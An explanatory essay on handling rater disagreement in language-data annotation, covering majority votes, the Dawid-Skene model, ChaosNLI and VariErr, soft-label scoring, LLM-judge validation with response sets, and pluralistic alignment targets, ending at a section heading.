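The simplest way to choose a gold label when raters disagree is a majority vote. SNLI and MNLI, two large datasets for *natural language inference* (NLI), have five ratings for each test item. A rater reads a context and a statement, then decides whether the statement is definitely correct given the context (*entailment*), definitely incorrect (*contradiction*) or neither (*neutral*). Votes of three to two and five to zero produce the same gold label. Another method is *adjudication*, in which raters discuss their reasons until they agree on one label. Any label a rater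 gives up counts as an error.

A statistical method gives more weight to better raters. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often different people make errors in patient records when nobody knows the true entries. Their model assumes that every item has exactly one true category. It has a number π for how common each category is, and numbers θ for how often each rater gives each label to items of each true category. The probability that an item belongs to category k is then proportional to:

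π(k) · θ₁(rater 1's label, given k) · θ₂(rater 2's label, given k) · …

The algorithm starts with a guess at the true categories, such as the majority votes, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing significantly.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the model assigns a higher probability to the minority label. Category 1 makes up 20% of items and category 2 makes up 80%. Two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2, but the first two wrongly choose category 1 for 40% and 30% of category 2 items. Multiplying each category's share of items by the three raters' probabilities of choosing these labels for items in that category gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8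 = 0.0768 for category 2. Dividing each product by their sum gives probabilities of 11% and 89%.

This improves on voting when each item has one true category. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowd workers rating each sentence. For most sentences, the model assigned high probability to one meaning, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly. But this result depends on the assumption that the word has one true meaning in each sentence, because the model only distributes probability among candidates for that meaning.

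The premise causes trouble when a minority consistently reads items differently. Suppose five people rate 100 comments. Four of them find 40 comments offensive and 60 acceptable. The fifth agrees about the 40 but also finds 30 of the others offensive, because they are jokes about a group she belongs to. The model treats the four raters' view as the truth and estimates that she wrongly flags half of all acceptable comments. It then gives little weight to her votes for "offensive". The model cannot represent a comment that some people reasonably find offensive and others don't, so it counts her different reading as error.

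*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people rated each tweet for hate speech. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the immigrants labeled the tweet as hate speech and the others did not. The dataset breaks ties at random, so these tweets got random gold labels. With one more rater who shared the second group's view, the gold label for each of these tweets would have been "no hate".

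### Why an agreement coefficient is not enough

Researchers often check label quality with an agreement coefficient such as Cohen's kappa. A low value shows that raters disagree but not why.

Suppose two raters sort items into two equally common categories. In one dataset, every item has a clear answer, but each rater carelessly gets 10% wrong at random. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), which is 82% of the time. In a second dataset, the raters are careful, but 36% of the items are ambiguous, and each rater is equally likely to choose either category for them. They agree on the 64% that are clear and on half of the rest, which is again 82%. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64 for both datasets. Better training would reduce the careless errors, but the ambiguous items would still be ambiguous.

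Repeating the task or adding raters can distinguish the two cases. If the raters repeated the task after forgetting their answers, the careless ones would change their answers on 18% of items, while careful raters with stable readings would change none. With many more raters, every item in the careless dataset would approach a 90–10 split, while the ambiguous dataset would have some unanimous items and some evenly split ones.

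A high agreement coefficient can also be misleading. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of texts in which raters tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement.

### Disagreement that survives more ratings

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that a crowd's ratings usefully represent the range of reasonable interpretations of a sentence. A later paper on their method, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), explains that datasets seldom capture that range because either too few people rate each item or a majority vote removes the differences. Aroyo and Welty also claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely related to consensus. Their practical proposal does not need this claim, because a sentence can be ambiguous as a matter of fact, and that is reason enough to record how people read it.

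The best-known evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people rate each of nearly 500 sentence pairs on a graded scale. Disagreement very often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied how much context the raters saw.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, did this on a larger scale. Their dataset, *ChaosNLI*, has 100 new ratings for each of 4,645 items, or 464,500 in all. The 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI were chosen because their original raters split three to two. The other 1,532 come from αNLI, where raters choose which of two hypotheses better explains how one event led to another.

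Careless workers could have produced false disagreement, so Nie and colleagues tested everyone on items with a nearly unanimous answer. Workers had to pass an entry test and a training phase. About one in ten of the items they then labeled was a hidden check, and anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% was blocked. Accuracy on the checks settled at around 92%. An error rate of about 8% would split a clear item roughly 92 to 8, far from evenly, though workers may make more mistakes on harder items.

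Some of the original disagreements disappeared with more ratings. In one item, the context describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. The new majority differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Since Nie and colleagues had selected contested items, these changes affect only about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. On αNLI, where they rated the whole development set, the new majority differed from the old label on 11% of items.

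Other disagreements remained. In one item, a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and raters judged the statement that the person is "falling to safety with the parachute". The new ratings were 50 for entailment and 50 for neutral.

The splits were also reproducible. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of workers give another 100 ratings for each of 200 items from each source. They compared the two groups' ratings using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The distance between the groups was 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the source, while the best language model of the time was 0.21 to 0.31 away from the human distribution. The two groups' majority labels still differed on 14% of the MNLI items. When ratings are this close to an even split, collecting more votes will not produce a dependable gold label.

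Reproducible proportions don't prove that each person has a stable view, because a crowd guessing at random would also split about 50–50 each time it was asked. Testing whether individual views are stable requires asking the same people again.

### Errors that look like disagreement

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had raters review their own labels and each other's. Four raters, master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, first labelled 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI. They could choose several labels for an item and had to explain each in a sentence. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, each rater saw all the pairs without the raters' names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

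Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the raters who gave it still accepts their own explanation. If at least one does, they keep the label as legitimate variation.

In one item, the context says that preprints for a newspaper might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the statement says that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. On review, the raters who had chosen entailment and contradiction both rejected their own explanations, so only neutral remained. The original labels alone made the item look highly ambiguous.

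| | Explanations kept | Different labels per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| After raters withdrew their own | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| If a majority of the other raters had to accept them | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Of the 878 different labels across the items, 129 (about 15%) were errors by this definition. A good deal of the apparent variation therefore came from mistakes that the raters could recognise, but removing them still left an average of about 1.5 labels per item.

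The last row is harder to interpret. Requiring other people's approval gives the highest agreement, but it also brings back a majority vote. Of the 153 explanations for neutral that either test rejected, the writers still accepted 92 of their own. Some of these may have been mistakes the writers missed, and others may have been sound minority readings. Self-review also has a weakness, because raters saw everyone's explanations before judging and could have given up a reasonable view because others disagreed.

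An unpopular label was only weak evidence of an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 workers had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 least popular labels were errors. When they ranked the labels by how many explanations the other three raters had accepted, 47 of the top 100 were errors. GPT-4's ranking, which also used the explanations, had 46. Deleting rare labels to clean a dataset would therefore remove many that their raters still defend.

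VariErr's second round also lets researchers estimate the two sources of disagreement statistically. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) fits the data with a measurement-error model that separates item difficulty from stable differences between raters. The Dawid and Skene model has no term for difficulty, so it attributes a hard item's conflicting labels to the raters.

### Scoring against a soft label

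Once an evaluator has kept the distribution of ratings as a soft label, a system can predict that distribution instead of one category. The usual scores are *cross-entropy* and *Manhattan distance*. If p is the share of raters who chose each label and q is the probability the system gave it, then:

cross-entropy = −Σ p · ln q

Manhattan distance = Σ |p − q|

Suppose that 60% of raters call a comment acceptable and 40% call it offensive.

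| Prediction (acceptable, offensive) | Matches the majority label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | yes | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| (0.45, 0.55) | no | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Accuracy against the majority label is the same for the first two predictions, though the second gives almost no probability to a label that two in five raters chose. The third prediction scores lowest, even though it matches the raters' split much better than the second does.

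Under cross-entropy, a perfect prediction scores 0.67 here but 0 on a unanimous item, so the average score for a dataset partly reflects how much its raters disagree. The score also grows without limit as the predicted probability of a label that some rater chose approaches zero. Manhattan distance has neither problem, since it is 0 for every perfect prediction and never exceeds 2.

On an ordered scale, neither measure distinguishes a small error from a large one. If every rater gives a 2 out of 6, a prediction with all its probability on 3 has the same Manhattan distance as one with all its probability on 6. The *Wasserstein distance* multiplies the share of misplaced probability by how far it would have to move, so it is 1 for the first prediction and 4 for the second.

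Predicting how raters will split is a different task from choosing the answer that most of them agree with. If a system must either remove the comment or leave it up, leaving it up matches the judgment of 60% of these raters, which is the most any answer can reach. If the system instead chose at random in proportion to the soft label, it would leave the comment up 60% of the time and remove it 40% of the time, and its average agreement would fall to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

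A predicted probability of 0.6 for a label can also mean that 60% of people would choose it or that it has a 60% chance of being the single right answer. Soft-label scores are the same in both cases, so a good score doesn't prove that a system represents disagreement between raters rather than uncertainty about the right answer.

### Predicting distributions and individual raters

Researchers compare such systems in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi). Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third, which 15 teams entered. Its two tasks were to predict the distribution of ratings for each item and to predict the rating each person gave.

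To score predicted distributions, the organisers replaced the cross-entropy of earlier rounds with Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for scales. To score predictions of individual people's ratings, they used the share of wrong predictions for categories and the average distance from the person's rating, as a fraction of the scale's range, for scales. Lower scores are better on all four measures. The table gives the best score on each dataset, followed in brackets by the score of a baseline that always predicts the most frequent distribution or rating.

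| Dataset | Items | Raters per item | Distribution | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in replies, rated from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | 0.746 (1.170) | 0.156 (0.239) |
| Irony in social media replies, yes or no, nine languages | 18,778 | about 5 | 0.422 (0.518) | 0.289 (0.316) |
| Whether two questions are paraphrases, from −5 to 5 | 500 | the same 4 | 0.983 (3.231) | 0.080 (0.362) |
| NLI, first-round labels from VariErr | 500 | the same 4 | 0.233 (0.595) | 0.124 (0.345) |

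On irony, the best system mispredicted 28.9% of individual ratings, only slightly fewer than the 31.6% mispredicted by a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer. No other team did significantly better than this baseline. The best system's Manhattan distance of 0.422 means that it misjudged the share of raters who saw irony by about 21 percentage points on average.

Some of that error comes from having few raters. If 60% of a population would call a reply ironic, the share among five people drawn from it will be about 17 points off on average. That difference would count as error even for a system that predicted the population's share exactly. A system can do better only by predicting how the particular people who rated the item would label it. The three leading systems predicted individual raters' labels first and then combined them into a distribution.

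On paraphrases and NLI, the best systems came much closer to the raters, but under easier conditions. The same four people rated everything, and the top three systems used the raters' written explanations, which most applications wouldn't have. The test sets had only 50 items each. In all four datasets, every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well a system predicts a new rater.

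Another problem with the NLI scores is that the organisers used the labels from before the VariErr review, including those that raters later withdrew. For the item about newspaper preprints, a perfect score required giving some probability to both entailment and contradiction, although the raters who had chosen those labels no longer defended them. Soft labels include errors as well as reasonable variation unless someone removes the errors first.

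The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of a rater's earlier ratings as possible. These examples improved the model a great deal, while adding the rater's age, gender and other characteristics made almost no difference. Nationality and ethnicity did help another team's smaller model. Past ratings are probably the better guide where they exist, since people of the same age and gender can read a sarcastic reply very differently.

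In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the second-placed system, which gave GPT-4o ten of a rater's earlier ratings. It picked up personal habits, such as one rater's frequent use of 0 on the paraphrase scale. But the models they tested often predicted unanimity on simple-looking items that had divided the raters. In one exchange, someone recalls coins that went out of use long ago and another person replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found the reply ironic, though nothing in the post makes the irony obvious.

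Recent work on language models still relies heavily on ChaosNLI. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to study how step-by-step reasoning affects how closely a model matches the distribution of human ratings, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses its SNLI and MNLI items in work on training models with ambiguous labels. VariErr's 500 items also come from ChaosNLI. Much of what researchers know about label variation in NLI therefore depends on a few thousand English sentence pairs, most of which Nie and colleagues picked because five earlier raters had split three to two. The ratings have been public since 2020, so a new model may have been trained on them.

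### Correcting scores for raters who contradict themselves

A content filter must make one decision per comment, even if it predicts the range of opinion well. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore ask what share of people would agree with each decision. The raw ratings would understate this share because some are slips. Their method instead compares the decision with each rater's *primary label*, the label that person would give most often if they rated the item many times with no memory of earlier answers.

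The method first estimates how often a rating differs from the rater's primary label. Call this probability *s*. If somebody rates an item twice, the two ratings differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability r = 2s(1 − s). Solving for s gives:

s = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a Google Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million online comments, which includes about 100,000 repeated ratings. On comments that split raters roughly 60–40, individual raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so s is about 0.18.

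The next step removes the expected slips from the distribution. With two categories, a raw share p becomes:

(p − s) / (1 − 2s)

The correction changes a raw split of 60–40 to about 65–35. Slips make raters look more evenly divided than they are, so the correction always moves the split towards the majority. (The paper's example gives 54% and 28%, which the formula does not produce, but the split is almost the same after dropping the unassigned 18%.) The evaluator then draws at least ten labels per item from the corrected distribution and scores the classifier's decision against each.

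Scoring a classifier against the corrected distribution instead of gold labels can greatly lower its reported performance. For a classifier of toxic comments, *ROC AUC* is the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. One such classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.973 against gold labels to 0.726 against the corrected distribution, and the share of toxic ratings it caught fell from 83% to 50%.

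Much of this drop would occur with any classifier. Gordon and colleagues also scored a hypothetical system that always gives the majority label and so would be 100% accurate against gold labels.

| Task | Accuracy against raw ratings | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small images | 90.1% | 91.1% |
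| Meanings of words in context | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Gold labels do almost no harm for word meanings but are very misleading for credibility. On toxic comments, the imaginary system, which always gives the majority's verdict, had a ROC AUC of 0.734, barely above the real classifier's. Gordon and colleagues call such scores the highest any classifier could reach, which is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC. ROC AUC rewards finer rankings, so a system that scored each comment by the share of people who find it toxic would do better.

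The correction is approximate. Most datasets have no repeated ratings, so for the articles, images and word meanings, Gordon and colleagues estimated s from how well a statistical model could predict each rater's labels from those of similar raters. On the toxic comments, where they could also use repeated ratings, the model-based estimate gave the imaginary system a ROC AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734. When they checked the method on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, it moved the accuracy only 27% of the way towards the value based on those people's most frequent labels.

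It also gives no credit for a decision that differs from a rater's primary label, even if the rater would have accepted that decision too. To learn which decisions a rater would accept, evaluators have to ask for every option the rater considers reasonable (a response set).

### The limits of a distribution

Keeping every rating doesn't help much if each item has only a few. When a population is split 60–40, a majority vote of five people picks the less popular label 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for a vote of 100 people. Five ratings are also too few to tell a 60–40 item from an 80–20 one. An evaluator who wants soft labels on a fixed budget therefore has to collect ratings for fewer items. Dorner and Hardt gave the opposite advice for ranking two classifiers, which was to collect one label for each of many items.

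A distribution also describes only the people who were asked. For the Brexit tweets that divided the two groups, the soft label is 50–50 because half of the raters were Muslim immigrants. A random sample of British adults would include few Muslim immigrants, and "hate" might get only a small share of the votes. Both figures would be correct, but for different populations. Gordon and colleagues warn that unrepresentative raters can distort distribution-based scores more than gold-label scores, because a majority label often stays the same when the proportions change.

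Even a large and representative sample shows only what people think. If 40% of raters believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a system would need to give Sydney a probability of 0.4 to match their soft label. This is the right target for predicting what a population will say (distributional pluralism), but a bad one for a system that answers geography questions. The same problem is harder to resolve in the Brexit ratings. The immigrants may have recognised hostility that the others missed, or they may have applied a broader definition of hate. The vote is three to three in either case, so deciding between these explanations requires looking at the tweets and the raters' reasons.

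## Checking a judge when several ratings are reasonable

Before relying on an LLM judge, evaluators usually check how often its ratings match gold labels. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents remember long tasks, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect. The judge matched 92.67% of the labels, and the benchmark's developers concluded that it was reliable. The labellers could see a reference answer, so most items probably had one right rating. But evaluators also use this check for properties such as toxicity and helpfulness, where two different ratings of the same output can both be reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the check can then select the wrong judge.

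### Forced choices and response sets

An item has *rating indeterminacy* if more than one rating of it is reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) describes two causes, ambiguity and vagueness. The comment "You people are unbelievable" is ambiguous without the conversation around it, because it could be praise or abuse. An instruction to mark toxic comments is vague if it doesn't specify how rude a comment has to be.

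Most checks use *forced choice*, in which a rater must pick exactly one option. The alternative is to ask for every option the rater finds reasonable, which together form a *response set*. If the options are "toxic" and "not toxic", a rater's response set can be only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both.

A rating task is *fully specified* if every response set that raters might have contains just one option, and *underspecified* otherwise. The toxicity question is underspecified if any rater finds both answers reasonable. Adding a third option, "either could apply", would fix this by giving those raters one option that expresses their view.

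### From a rater's view to a recorded rating

In the model that Guerdan and colleagues propose, each rater has a *stable response set* for each item, containing the options that the rater really finds reasonable. Two things happen before a rating reaches the dataset. The rater may report the wrong set, for example by reading too quickly. Then, if the question allows only one answer, the rater picks one option from the reported set. The decomposition theorem combines these steps:

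O = F · (E · θ*)

θ* lists the share of raters with each stable set. E contains the probability that a rater with a given stable set reports each possible set, and F contains the probability of picking each option from a given reported set. O is the resulting share of raters who choose each option, which is the soft label an evaluator would see.

The theorem requires two independence assumptions. *Error independence* means the chance of a reporting error depends on the item and the rater's stable set, but not on who the rater is. *Forced choice independence* means the probability of picking each option depends only on the item and the reported set, so everyone who reports "both" for a comment is equally likely to pick "toxic".

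A second theorem shows that, even if raters never make errors, an evaluator can work out θ* from O only if the task is fully specified. In the toxicity example, two of the three response sets' shares can vary independently, but the forced choices give only one number, the share of raters who chose "toxic". Many different combinations of shares therefore produce the same soft label, and adding raters doesn't distinguish them.

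### How the better judge fails

Suppose 100 people rate a comment. Forty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 20 think only "not toxic" is, and 40 think both are. If the last 40 give the comment the benefit of the doubt, 60 people choose "not toxic", which becomes the gold label.

Two judges each rate the same comment 100 times. Judge A finds the same ratings reasonable as the people do, and answers "toxic" when it finds both reasonable. Judge B never finds both ratings reasonable.

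| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are | Choose "toxic" if forced | Find "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Judge A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Judge B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Judge A chooses "toxic" by 80 to 20, so the standard check marks it wrong. Judge B chooses "not toxic" by 60 to 40 and passes. Replacing the gold label with a soft label still favors B, since its forced choices match the human raters' exactly and get a perfect score. But if a platform wants to remove comments that at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic, A makes the right decision and B does not.

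Response sets show the difference. For each option, the evaluator records the share of raters whose set includes it. Among the human raters, the share is 80% for "toxic" and 60% for "not toxic". (The shares can add up to more than 100% because a set can include both options.) The evaluator then computes the same shares from the judge's response sets and scores the judge by the *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between the judge's shares and the human raters' shares. This error is 0 for A and 0.08 for B.

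### Filtering content and estimating prevalence

Guerdan and colleagues compare methods for choosing a judge by how well the chosen judge performs two tasks. One is *content filtering*, which classifies an output as toxic if the share of response sets that include "toxic" reaches a threshold τ. A judge's *decision consistency* is the share of items on which its ratings lead to the same decision as people's ratings.

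The other job is *prevalence estimation*, which means estimating what share of a system's outputs reaches the threshold. Here the error is the difference between the judge's estimate and the human raters'. A judge can estimate prevalence well and still filter badly, because the comments it wrongly flags and those it wrongly passes can cancel out.

Forced choices can also distort prevalence estimates when no judge is involved. If every comment were like the one in the table, the estimated prevalence of toxicity for τ = 0.5 would be zero with forced choices and 100% with response sets. The corrections that Fiedler studied would not remove this error, because they remove differences between a judge and its human labels, and this error is in the human labels.

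### The first test, on toxic comments

The first version of the paper tested five commercial models on 200 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments with human toxicity ratings. The researchers chose equal numbers of comments that about 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of raters had called toxic. The raters had made forced choices, so the researchers had to make an assumption about the raters' response sets. They tried several values of β, the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have found "toxic" reasonable.

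The standard check compares the judge's most common rating with the human raters' most common rating. It selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 for every β, because changing β doesn't change the forced choices. The next table compares the decision consistency of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small at τ = 0.5.

| β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
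| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.3, the selected judge's consistency is 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the best judge. The first version's figure of 34% worse performance comes from this comparison.

Mistral Small's numbers are suspicious, however. As β rises, more comments reach the threshold in the human ratings and none drop below it. If the model's own decisions stayed the same, its consistency could rise from 0.06 to 1.00 only if it flagged at least 94% of the comments. A filter that removes nearly everything is useless, so the table is poor evidence that Mistral Small was the better judge in any practical sense. The table does show that the ranking of judges can depend on a quantity that forced choices don't reveal.

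The researchers also had no measurement of β among people. To argue that 0.3 was plausible, they estimated β for the judges, getting values from 0.04 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 0.44 (Mistral Small). That range is too wide to show which judge the evaluator should have picked.

### Simulations and a wider test

The first version also simulated 50 judges on 100 items with known response sets. Selecting a judge by how often it matched the most common human choice was unreliable when people and judges resolved "both" in opposite directions, as with judge A. Random reporting errors by people mattered less, even at a rate of 30%, because they affected every judge's measured agreement in much the same way.

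Going from one human rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than anything else the researchers varied. One rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well as three on an underspecified task. Every comparison used 100 items, so these results don't contradict Dorner and Hardt's advice to collect one label each for many items. Nobody compared three ratings on each of 100 items with one rating on each of 300.

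The latest version covers nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including ones on factuality, helpfulness and relevance. At worst, judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. Guerdan and colleagues report in the notes to their published code that changes in the ranking were common across tasks. In one case, the standard check ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

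This is better evidence than five models on one dataset, but it still relies partly on assumed response sets, since the sample code for Civil Comments fills them in with β = 0.4. All the models are at least a year old, and newer judges may resolve "both" differently. The algebra behind the problem doesn't depend on the model, but the size of the loss is uncertain for any current judge.

### Collecting response sets

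The first recommendation is to specify the task fully where possible, by adding context, sharpening the definition or adding options. An extra option only helps if raters use it. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per scenario chose the better of two actions or "neutral", and only 7% of votes were neutral. Most people may have had a preference, or they may have picked a side because such questions usually require it. The study counted each neutral vote as half a vote for each action, so ten neutral raters produce the same result as five firm supporters of each side.

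When several ratings remain reasonable, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets and selecting the judge with the lowest mean squared error. How much extra work this takes depends on the task. They suggest that ticking both "yes" and "no" may be less tiring than struggling to choose one, while a long list of options may take more time, but they haven't measured either.

Evaluators who already have forced-choice ratings don't need to start over. According to the notes, about 100 *paired ratings*, in which the same person gives both a forced choice and a response set, are enough to reconstruct the missing sets reasonably well. But that number may be too small for a close decision. Suppose 70 of the 100 raters choose "not toxic" and 21 of those also accept "toxic". The estimate of β is then 0.3, with a 95% interval from about 0.19 to 0.41. In the Civil Comments table, Claude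 Sonnet 3.5 is the best judge at some values in that interval and Mistral Small is the best at others.

A single β for the whole dataset is also a crude approximation. Someone who rates "Thanks for the link" as not toxic will almost never also find "toxic" reasonable, but someone who rates a sarcastic insult as not toxic might often do so. Paired ratings should therefore come mostly from contested items, where they affect the decision.

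If new ratings are impossible, the notes suggest trying a range of β values to see whether the same judge still ranks first. As a last resort, they recommend comparing forced-choice distributions by Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that Nie and colleagues used. This worked better in the tests than matching majority labels, but it can't solve the basic problem because judge B would still get a perfect score.

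Response sets can also leave out ratings that a rater accepts. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites survey research in which people told to select all that apply tended to stop at the first plausible option. If half of the 40 raters who accept both ratings in the toxicity example ticked only "not toxic", the share of response sets including "toxic" would fall from 80% to 60%. In the 2026 study, raters instead answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each label separately. This design seems safer when there are only a few options.

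On some tasks, response sets may add little. For *GEB-Bench* (2026), people identified abstract patterns in pictures, stories and mathematical statements, and could mark several labels as plausible. Among submissions where the intended label was hidden, 86.1% gave only that label and 87.0% included it, so less than 1% marked it alongside another. But the raters could see models' predictions while they worked, which may have discouraged them from considering alternatives. A small pilot with paired ratings would show whether a task has enough indeterminacy to justify collecting response sets.

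### Simpler ways to handle disagreement

Other evaluators in 2026 have dealt with disagreement without collecting response sets, for example by setting contested items aside. *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for testing judges of multi-episode drama, had five people compare 135 pairs of scripts. At least four of the five preferred the same version in 114 pairs, and the other 21 went into a disagreement set. This is better than giving every pair a winner, but a four-to-one vote doesn't prove that the losing version is worse. If two versions are equally good and each person picks one at random, at least four of the five will agree 37.5% of the time.

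Averaging the ratings has a different problem. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared judges with the average score of three people who had rated models' reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the people barely agreed with each other (α = 0.09), and the judges' rank correlations with the human average were only 0.16 to 0.33. With agreement that low, the highest correlation one could expect is about 0.48 by a standard formula, even for a judge that perfectly tracked what the three people's ratings had in common. A low correlation may therefore be due as much to disagreement among the raters as to the judge's errors.

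A third option is to compare the judge with each person separately. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) did this with 50 responses. Three human raters found 54%, 52% and 70% of them appropriate. All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the evidence of leniency was weaker against the most lenient rater. Separate comparisons show that the result depends on the rater, but not whether the stricter raters would have accepted the lenient rater's verdicts as reasonable, which a response set would show.

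### Whose errors, and which threshold

The assumption that errors don't depend on the rater is doubtful for the items that matter most here. People who don't know a coded insult will miss it far more often than its targets do. If a judge misses the same insults, the human errors will make it look better than a judge that catches them. Guerdan and colleagues prove that errors of this kind can reverse a ranking, so their reassuring simulation results apply to errors unrelated to the differences between judges.

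The first version's simulations treated all the variation in a judge's ratings as a real range of readings, but judges also make errors. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores vary so much between runs that in the worst case they are almost arbitrary. A judge that sometimes answers "toxic" and sometimes "not toxic" may be inconsistent without finding both answers reasonable.

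The framework also discounts a rater's choice between two reasonable options, although that choice can carry information. The 40 people who gave the comment the benefit of the doubt may have done so on principle. A platform that wants to match the decisions people would make has some reason to prefer a judge that also tends to give the benefit of the doubt.

Response sets also leave the choice of threshold to the evaluator. In the example, 80% of people find "toxic" a reasonable rating for the comment, and 60% find "not toxic" reasonable. A rule that removes comments when at least half of people find "toxic" reasonable would delete this one, but raising the threshold to 85% would leave it up. A rule that keeps comments when at least half find "not toxic" reasonable would also leave it up. More ratings would make these percentages more precise, but to choose a rule, the evaluator must still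 decide whether it is worse to leave up a toxic comment or to delete a harmless one.

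## Evaluating answers to questions of contested value

A platform that decides whether to delete a borderline comment has to favor some people's values over others'. Users also ask AI systems about such conflicts directly, for example whether a city should close more streets to cars. These questions have no single correct answer, so an evaluator must first decide how a system should handle the disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues define three possible goals for the system, and an answer that fully meets one can fail another.

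### Three targets for one question

*Overton pluralism* requires a system to present all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to a question x, and M(x) is the set that the system presents, the target is:

M(x) = W(x)

*Steerable pluralism* applies when the system also receives a perspective *a*, such as a value, a school of thought or a group of people. The system's answer M(x, a) should faithfully reflect that perspective.

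*Distributional pluralism* requires the system to give each answer y as often as a chosen population G does:

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x)

Evaluators can measure the mismatch with the same distances they use to score soft labels. One is the *total variation distance*, which is half the Manhattan distance and so runs from 0 to 1.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) apply all three targets to the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" In their hypothetical city, 50% of people want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. Suppose three systems answer this question many times. In the steering test, the user adds that access for people with limited mobility should come first. Suppose this priority leads to expansion with exemptions, but the systems ignore it and answer as before.

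| System | Views covered per answer | Answers that follow the user's priority | Total variation distance from the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presents all three views | 3 of 3 | 0% | 1 |
| Presents one view at a time, as often as residents hold it | 1 of 3 | 30% | 0 |
| Always recommends expansion with exemptions | 1 of 3 | 100% | 0.7 |

Each system does best on one target. The first has the largest possible distance because no resident answers by listing all three views. A system that adapted its behavior to the request could do well on every target. Sorensen and colleagues suggest Overton pluralism for advice, steerable pluralism for customization, and distributional pluralism for simulating how a population would answer a survey.

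### Coverage, validity and a named population

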